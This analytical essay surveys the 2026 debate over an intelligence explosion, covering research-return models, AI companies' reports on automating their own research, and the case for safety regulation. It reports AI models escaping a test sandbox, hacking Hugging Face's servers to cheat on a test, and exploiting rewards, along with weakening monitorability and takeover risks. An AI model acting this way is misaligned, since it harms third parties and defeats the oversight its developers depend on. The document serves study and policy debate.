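# Why public discussion of an intelligence explosion often leaves out the case for safety, and whether safety language serves the leading AI companies

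## What an intelligence explosion is and who takes part in the debate

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI-driven improvements to AI speed up further improvements. The idea dates from the 1960s. In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI models began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and some of their leaders wrote that the process had started. People disagree about whether an explosion will follow, how dangerous it would be and who should have a say over it. Some public accounts never argue that an explosion would be dangerous, and when an AI company does argue this, critics reply that talk of danger protects the leading companies.

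### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good had been a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

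Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations of the passage sometimes leave out that condition. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) ends the quotation where Good says human intelligence would be left behind, though he soon lists the dangers separately.

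"Unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the research runs short of something it needs, such as computing power. Each machine could then be better than the last but take longer to develop.

### Two terms that people often run together

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. Writers disagree about how much of the research the AI has to do. Ord counts everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon taper off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says that by this definition "we are not there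 yet". Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements differ partly because AI progressed in those three months and partly because they use different definitions.

An intelligence explosion is defined by how fast AI progresses. AI could take over all of AI research while progress stayed steady or even slowed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the word for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and call the looser sense "self-sustaining acceleration". Ord shows that some growth falls between ordinary exponential growth and the strict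 definition, because it outpaces every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, so the looser sense is the useful one for public debate.

### The simplest model

Most recent analysis is about whether better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion while computing power stays fixed. Chan and colleagues say this is because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years.

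Let *A* be the level of AI software. One way to picture it is as the number of automated researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. Let *R* be all the research effort anyone has ever put in, and suppose that

*A* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the return to research effort. If doubling the effort doubles the software level, *r* is 1; if it quadruples the level, *r* is 2. Suppose AI does all the research, so new effort arrives at rate *A*.

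To double *A*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). But once *A* has doubled, the automated workforce is twice as large and gets through effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. That ratio is below 1 when *r* is above 1. Starting from a first doubling of 12 months, the model gives these times:

| *r* | Growth in total effort per doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 10th |
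|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | × 1.78 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| 1.0 | × 2.00 | 12 months | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.8 | × 2.38 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 57.1 |

Even in the bottom row, AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. In the top row, the doubling times add up to about 110 months. Software quality in the model becomes infinite at that point, which is a sign that the model no longer describes anything real. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually drop below 1, because computation has physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

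The fuller version that economists use splits *r* in two. One parameter, λ, measures how much it helps to have more researchers at the same time, given that some of them duplicate each other's work. The other, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Then *r* = λ/β, and progress accelerates when λ is larger than β. (Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. It also has its threshold at 1, but the numbers are not comparable.)

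### How large is *r*?

The most cited estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency in three branches of AI. Their central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are about 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The last two intervals include values at which progress would fade.

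Chan and colleagues used the central estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if AI did all the research. The averages across the three branches are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in roughly a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This assumes that *r* stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

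Ho and Whitfill are more doubtful about their numbers than many who quote them. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, and language models rely on a design trick that owes much to work in computer vision. They also tried a second method, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget, and the inputs they list give an *r* slightly under 1. Research also requires compute (computing power) for experiments. If compute accounts for about two thirds of what research needs, and its supply stays fixed while the number of AI researchers soars, they reckon that all their estimates should be divided by three, which would put every one below 1.

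Whether that correction is right depends on how far cleverness can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) modelled this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, for a world where AI can perfectly replace human AI researchers. Chan and colleagues conclude from that work that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, and they say that nobody has the data to tell whether experiments have to grow this way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a further complication by separating the returns from running AI more cheaply from the returns from AI becoming able to do tasks that only humans could do before. In that model, an explosion requires the smaller of the two to exceed 1, so a high estimate based on efficiency alone would not settle whether one would occur.

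Looking at current practice, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%, and rising. This is compatible with an *r* above 1, because estimates of *r* describe what would happen after full automation, while the 9% applies when people still do much of the work. Together, the studies suggest that a self-sustaining explosion was not under way when they were published, but they don't settle whether full automation would start one.

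### What the companies report about their own research

Anthropic's figures from June 2026 are the most detailed. As of May, its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that they produced around four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

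Research ability is harder to measure than code output, and the results are more uneven. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. In another test, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong choice and asked its models what they would do next. Another Claude model judged the best model's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

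In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announces that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, up from less than one before June. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities.

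Chan and colleagues cite two more company statements. Anthropic reported in September that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Google said, in a statement published in May by the nonprofit evaluator METR, that it uses AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". This description is hard to compare with other measures of AI use.

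The companies report all of these figures themselves, and most of the figures measure activity. AI companies have reasons to look advanced, and few outsiders have the access needed to check the figures. Still, the companies publish caveats that weaken their own headline claims, and the figures consistently suggest that AI does a large and growing part of the labour while people choose the direction.

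### Safety, governance and incumbents

In this debate, safety means technical and organisational work to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from humans losing control of them. Training a model to be honest is one example. Much of this work is alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Governance means the laws, institutions and agreements that determine who may build AI, under what checks, and who can stop them, such as a law that lets an outside auditor halt a model's training.

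People often treat technical safety work and outside oversight as one subject, but a company can do plenty of safety work while nobody outside has any power over it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue against the view that everything depends on alignment. An AI system that obeys its owner offers no protection if the owner wants to seize power, and they name takeover by whoever controls such a system as a separate danger.

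An incumbent is a company that already leads the market for the most capable AI models. In 2026 the main incumbents are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Who takes part

The companies are both building the technology and warning about it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki also writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and asks for mandatory safety standards.

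Governments can force companies to disclose their work or to stop it, and they also want the economic and military advantages of AI. California, New York and the European Union have written reporting rules, but Chan and colleagues find them inadequate for tracking how companies use AI in their own research.

Safety advocates are researchers, nonprofits and campaigners who take loss of control seriously and want slower or better supervised development. They overlap with the companies. For example, Chan's co-authors include the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

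Critics of concentrated power think the danger lies in the companies themselves. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, draws on the technology critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff to argue that stories of superintelligence divert attention from surveillance, lost jobs and a few firms' control of computing. El Louadi also wrote in November 2025 that recursive self-improvement had never been observed in any sustained form. The company reports of 2026 have weakened that claim, but the complaint about power doesn't depend on it and might be stronger if the companies are right about where their research is heading.

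Opponents of regulation expect rules to slow down a useful technology or let foreign rivals take the lead. Some also suspect that incumbents want safety rules to keep competitors out. Critics of concentrated power often share that suspicion but, unlike opponents of regulation, they want governments to do more about the leading companies.

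## The argument that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous

An intelligence explosion is not dangerous by definition. It could bring cures as quickly as it brings weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse, who want people to prepare for one, do not claim that a faster pace of progress would be worse than the usual one. Getting from speed to danger, and from danger to laws, takes five premises:

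1. Automated research could raise AI capabilities much faster than before.
2. Methods for understanding and controlling AI will not automatically keep pace.
3. Failures of more capable systems do more harm and are harder to reverse.
4. Competition punishes a developer that slows down alone.
5. Developers do not bear the full cost of failure, so voluntary restraint is not enough.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, anyone building AI should put more effort into controlling it, and perhaps build it more slowly. But these premises don't show that a law is needed, because a developer that had no rivals and had to pay for all the damage its systems did could accept them and slow down out of self-interest. Real developers have rivals (premise 4) and can leave much of the damage to other people (premise 5), so the case for governance depends on those two premises. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can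 therefore consistently oppose regulation by denying either one.

### The Hugging Face incident

One event in the summer of 2026 bears on most of these premises. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models, and had lowered their usual safeguards because the test ran in a sandbox, an environment that should have had no connection to the outside world. Without being told to, the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI said the models were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026).

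Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. They also got into parts of OpenAI's own systems. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet, and a monitoring tool had raised another warning on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The company has since conceded that it could have reacted sooner.

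OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes how the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) to solve hard tasks. Constantin adds that OpenAI found a cause in its own training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

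Some people object to calling this a case of AI going rogue. The social scientist Hannes Cools told the Associated Press that switching off safeguards is a human decision, and that talk of an AI acting on its own draws some criticism away from the company. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's hacking. Both can be right, since people chose to lower the safeguards and let the test continue, but the models selected a target that nobody had given them.

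### Premise 1: faster research

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for this premise from growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. This has little effect on total research effort while AI does a small part of the world's research, but once AI's contribution rivals the human one, the total grows at closer to AI's rate. They think this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, with the biggest gains in fields like mathematics and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive.

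The main objection is that AI research may run short of chips for experiments. This bottleneck would matter less if better researchers could learn as much from fewer experiments.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models design experiments, using eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to design the next one. Sherburn also gave the problems to 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could match that standard with less than half the computing, which in effect made each chip worth 2.3 chips, though the 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

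Among leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for a year, it would grow sixteenfold, and a shortage of chips would matter much less. But the trend is less than a year old, and when Sherburn measured the quality of the final results instead, the models were improving no faster than before. The test also supplies the problem. Choosing one is a large part of research, and AI has done worse at it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a trial in which leading AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers rejected "unambiguously".

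AI can already find ways to use scarce chips more efficiently once someone has posed a good problem. That is enough to speed up research, but it doesn't show whether the speed-up would continue if people stopped choosing the problems.

### AI as normal technology

A different objection is that even if AI improves quickly, the world would not change quickly as a result. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually while people stayed in control of them.

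Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and changing how people and organisations work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

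Danger slows adoption further. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are so dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that societies will have time to adapt. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They also think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

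They say this argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. That claim is the argument's weak point. A company that automates its own research is both the inventor and the adopter, so it doesn't have to wait for other organisations to change. AI already writes most of Anthropic's new code, for example. And the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that the economy will change overnight, but it is much weaker evidence that AI research won't speed up or that undeployed models are harmless.

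Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved closer to premise 1. In 2025 they rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and thought that keeping control of AI required no drastic policy. In the November 2026 essay, written with Rishi Bommasani to announce a new research organisation, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, want early warnings of recursive self-improvement, and call for "dramatic institutional change". They still expect people and organisations to set the pace at which society changes.

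Kapoor and two colleagues chart the debate on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They place many AI chief executives high on the first and low on the second, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down because they too think its capabilities alone determine its effects. People who want AI to fit around existing professions and rules are low on the first and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both AI and its bottlenecks seriously. For example, if clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs, they want to know whether trials can be made faster. They regard alignment as one of many defences against AI's risks, and resilience as the most neglected.

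### Premise 2: control may not keep pace

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another and block harmful actions. The monitor reads the other model's actions and, often, its written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has been testing how well this can work on new models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will behave as intended.

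Better monitoring also isn't enough if people ignore the alerts. In the Hugging Face case, the monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue. If AI research sped up, staff would have more alerts to judge and less time for each.

The best reply to premise 2 is that AI can speed up safety research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model and used the scores to improve it. The best methods significantly reduced all ten. They also worked on tests the agents had not trained for and on models more than four times larger.

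Chen and colleagues then gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to work on the same problems. The researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best ones, and the agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas. This is a strong result, though eight hours is not long to develop a training method, so the comparison doesn't show what a good human team could do in a month.

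All ten failures had public benchmarks, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose them. Other safety problems have no such benchmark, so an automated researcher could get them wrong without anyone noticing. Two examples are how people can supervise a system that is better than they are at the task, and how to find out what a model knows but does not report.

Models are also weaker at judging which safety research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected 92 pairs of research proposals on which experienced safety researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree with the preferences 77% of the time.

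Safety research may not speed up as much as capability research, even though both have parts that can't be measured, because its failures can be harder to detect. A method that doesn't make a model more capable usually gets a disappointing score, but a model that has only learned to look honest on a test can get an excellent one. The LessWrong author frmsaul (2026) gives a related example in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, which is that no simple number shows whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

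The word "automatically" also matters in premise 2. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automated safety research as a way for safety to keep up, one that becomes more important as AI begins to build itself. Companies therefore have to choose to do this research and devote computing power to it, and frmsaul complains that they are far more intent on automating capability research. The August results thus give good grounds for hope about the measurable half of the problem, but they do not refute premise 2.

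Slowing down helps only if people can do something useful with the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

### Premise 3: bigger failures that are harder to undo

Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and cost little, but worries about the same behaviour in more capable models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei, who heads an AI company, gives no calculation for this forecast. But it is hard to deny the simpler point behind the forecast, that a system with the wrong aims does more harm as it gets better at achieving them.

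Faster technological change makes mistakes harder to correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's technological change happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that with only a day to decide, the United States would have taken a different and much riskier course. People normally learn to govern a technology by trial and error, and an intelligence explosion might not leave time for that.

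Some mistakes are hard to reverse however fast AI advances. Perrigo (2026) notes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that once a company releases a model for free download, finding and destroying every copy is almost impossible, even if the model proves dangerous.

Societies do recover from technological failures, however, and sometimes come out better protected. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading. Hugging Face also recovered. It detected the intrusion itself and fought it with a Chinese open-weights model (one that anyone can download and run) after a closed model refused to help.

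According to Perrigo, Nvidia concluded that defenders need advanced AI they can run and adapt themselves. That may be right, but such a defence works only while the defender's AI can cope with the attacker's. Amodei also fears that attackers have a built-in advantage in hacking and biological weapons. Resilience is a convincing answer to failures small enough to learn from, but not much of an answer to a first failure so large that there is no second chance. Premise 3 requires only a modest probability of such a failure.

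### Premise 4: the cost of slowing down alone

Two companies that would both rather develop AI slowly and carefully will still race if each would lose its customers and best staff by slowing down alone. OpenAI gives this kind of reason for focusing on recursive self-improvement, saying that it needs to stay at the frontier.

Amodei's proposals fit the same pattern. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, whatever its rivals do. But Amodei wants companies, and eventually governments, to act together to limit the pace of progress. So Anthropic is acting alone on the step that doesn't require it to fall behind. We would expect this if premise 4 is true, though a company that preferred not to slow down would behave the same way.

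Amodei has also long argued that competition can reward caution. If a careful company does well, customers come to expect care and rivals have to match it. This "race to the top" is plausible for faults that customers can see, such as a model that leaks their data, but less so for risks that arise inside the company. Nobody had bought the internal model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so customers could not have switched to a rival over it until after the damage.

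Companies can coordinate on things they already want to do. Within a week of OpenAI's admission, many of them had signed a letter against banning open-weights models, and dozens had formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. But an agreement to slow down would require each company to give something up and trust its rivals to do the same. Amodei adds that some forms of such an agreement are legally difficult without government support. If so, even voluntary coordination needs some help from governments.

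### Premise 5: who pays for failure

In a hypothetical case, a company worth $500 billion can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model without further testing, but there is a 1% chance that the model causes $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, five times the gain. But the company can't lose more than the $500 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. It therefore expects to profit from releasing the model, even if a court would make it pay everything it owns.

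The natural objection to premise 5 is that liability law makes companies pay for the harm they do. This should work for damage that a company can afford. In the example, the company would pay for all damage up to $500 billion, assuming that victims could prove their case and collect. Damage beyond that would cost the company nothing more, so liability would give it no further reason for caution. Economists call a company that can't pay for all the harm it does "judgment-proof".

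The damage at Hugging Face was far below any such limit, so the law had a fair chance of working there. But TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue and instead asked for $100 million in computing power and complete records of what the models had done. A company may have many reasons not to sue, and a payment would still make OpenAI bear some of the cost. The request for records, though, suggests that a victim who wants to prove what an AI system did may need evidence that only the developer holds.

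Reporting rules could help with that, but Constantin says Europe's rules may not cover the model that did most of the work. Premise 5 is therefore strongest for catastrophes and for harm that outsiders can't trace. For ordinary accidents, better liability law might be enough.

### Danger from AI that obeys

Premises 2 and 3 concern AI that acts against its developers' wishes. Even if AI did exactly what its owner wanted, a company or government that was far ahead could use it to take power that nobody could take back, a danger MacAskill and Moorhouse call human takeover.

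The argument starts from premise 1, because faster research can turn a small lead into a large one. According to Perrigo, open models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the best closed ones. If only the leader's research became ten times faster, the leader would make two and a half to five years' worth of progress in those three to six months.

A lead in AI technology becomes political power if AI can replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Dictators depend on soldiers and officials, and chief executives depend on engineers, all of whom can refuse orders. Replacing them with AI that reliably obeyed one person would remove that check. Solving alignment in the narrow sense of making AI follow its owner's instructions would therefore make this danger worse.

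The slow-adoption objection is more persuasive here than it was against premise 1. Controlling a country requires not only software but also weapons, infrastructure and organisations, which take time to change. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would give other people the means to resist. Both points depend on the leader not pulling too far ahead.

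This danger is a reason for governance even without premises 4 and 5, since people who want to seize power won't restrain themselves. The rules would have to bind governments as well as companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. They think agreements to share power are feasible only before an explosion begins.

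These remedies can conflict with the concern behind premise 3. When more people have access to powerful AI, it is harder for one of them to dominate the rest, but more of them could use it to do irreversible harm. Restricting it to a few closely supervised developers reduces the risk of such harm but increases the risk that one of them dominates everyone else.

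## What public scenarios and policy documents say and leave out

People who write about the future of AI can stop short of the case for danger at four points:

1. They do not mention an intelligence explosion.
2. They describe an explosion but do not call it dangerous.
3. They call it dangerous but give no reason.
4. They argue that it would be dangerous but propose no public rule.

Suppose a company announces that AI will soon do most of its research. If it says nothing more, readers may see this only as news about productivity. If it adds that the change carries serious risks, they learn that the company is worried, but they can't judge whether it should be. If it explains that testing a model for safety takes six weeks and that it will soon have a better model every two weeks, they have a reason they can check and dispute. They still don't know who, if anyone, could make the company wait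 for its tests.

Some writers and officials address part of the case for safety and reject it, which is different from leaving it out. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed fast takeoff in 2025 and gave reasons for not expecting it. The Trump administration has also been open about why it dislikes rules. The White House's June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations" that hinder American leadership. It also lists a December 2025 order meant to spare AI companies the cost of complying with many different state laws. Anyone who wants public rules has to answer that argument about costs.

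Short extracts can also make authors look more careless than they are. A reader who saw only Ord's shortened quotation from Good would miss the dangers that Ord lists soon afterwards. Showing that an author leaves out the case for danger requires reading the whole text, even though one passage can be enough to show that the author makes it.

### Five documents compared

The table compares five documents from 2025 and 2026 on the four points. They are prominent contributions by researchers, AI companies and the White House, not a random sample, so they can't show how common each omission is.

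| Document | AI speeding up AI research | Danger | Reason given | Public rule or measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | A century of technological progress in under ten years | Loss of control, or takeover by whoever controls the AI | Too little time to correct mistakes; obedient AI is no protection against its owner | Spread data centres and chip production across democracies |
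| Anthropic's policy framework, June 2026 | AI is automating AI research | Amplifies loss of control and other risks | Improved systems could be much harder to control | A larger role for government than transparency laws provide |
| Pachocki's *An Alien Mind*, 2026 | OpenAI focuses its research on it | Scaling at full speed for much longer would be unsafe | No lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough | Mandatory safety standards |
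| Amodei's September essay, 2026 | Already making progress much faster | Could outrun human control | The Hugging Face incident, and similar ones elsewhere | Require companies to admit embedded evaluators |
| The White House Accord, September 2026 | Not mentioned | Names hazards such as hacking, but not an explosion | Company responsibility and public trust | None yet; signatories allow that laws may come |

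Four of the five documents carry the argument from faster research through to some public measure. The exception is the one the president signed. So by autumn 2026, anyone who looked could find the case for danger, including in documents from the companies themselves.

The case for safety takes only a few sentences and would fit easily on a one-page agreement. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework in the table, lists loss of control as a risk because systems could become much harder to control as they improve. It then lists automated research as something that could make this risk and two others worse. Anthropic had supported state laws requiring companies to describe their safety practices publicly, but it concludes that with AI accelerating this fast, "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

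A company can also call for public rules on grounds other than safety. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, also from June 2026, OpenAI writes that democratic processes should decide how fast AI advances, not any single lab, company or interest group. This argument is about who has the right to decide, so someone who thought AI was perfectly safe could accept it, as could a legislature that wanted AI to advance faster. OpenAI does want new public institutions to evaluate advanced models, so that governments can find out whether more safeguards or "other precautionary measures" are needed.

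The slow pace of legislation gives governments another reason to act early, even without an intelligence explosion. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay with the same title as Anthropic's framework, notes that Congress can take several years to act. Four years before the essay appeared, AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and now they write most of the code at the leading companies. A legislature that waits until the danger is obvious may therefore pass a law written for outdated models. Amodei bases the forecast of further progress on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI improves predictably as developers use more computing power. If AI research also accelerated, this delay would matter more.

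The case for safety also doesn't depend on predicting disaster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an earlier essay on AI's risks, Amodei wrote that nothing in it was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He acknowledged that AI might not advance nearly as fast as he imagined, or that the risks might never materialise, but he still thought some government action binding everyone would be necessary. These views are consistent, because people often take precautions against things that will probably not happen.

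### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an agreement on how the companies would check their own AI. The company leaders were Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the agreement is two pages long, including a page for the signatures.

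The companies promised four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in ways nobody intended.
2. A separate internal team makes sure that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
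4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that problems are fixed.

The signatories do give reasons for these controls. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces most of the wording, they begin by making each company responsible for the safety of what it develops and for earning the trust of its customers and the public. They say the controls are meant to give everyone confidence that the technology is "operating as intended", and call them "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone".

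These reasons explain why a company would want to be trusted, but not what could make the future unsafe. The passages that Webindia123 reproduces do not mention AI doing AI research or the possibility of progress speeding up. The closest they come is a promise to meet regularly and update safety standards as models become more capable. The clause about hacking seems to come from recent experience. Mascellino notes that it followed disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other people's systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported models reaching beyond their test environments.

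Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, which is what an intelligence explosion is supposed to produce. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" in the accord means AI in general, because Trump prefers that name. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". Under that order, an official could use the term for the administration's new chatbot, which helps people use government services. Anyone who counts how often American officials mention superintelligence after September 2026 will therefore have to read each mention to see which meaning the official intended.

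Short agreements don't usually need to explain their reasons. Building codes can require fire doors without explaining that fire is dangerous because everyone already agrees that it is. But the people behind the Accord did not agree about AI. Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down and told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads Sacks's statement as a declaration that the job was done. The Accord's text is consistent with either view because it doesn't describe the danger, so readers can't judge from it whether the controls are enough.

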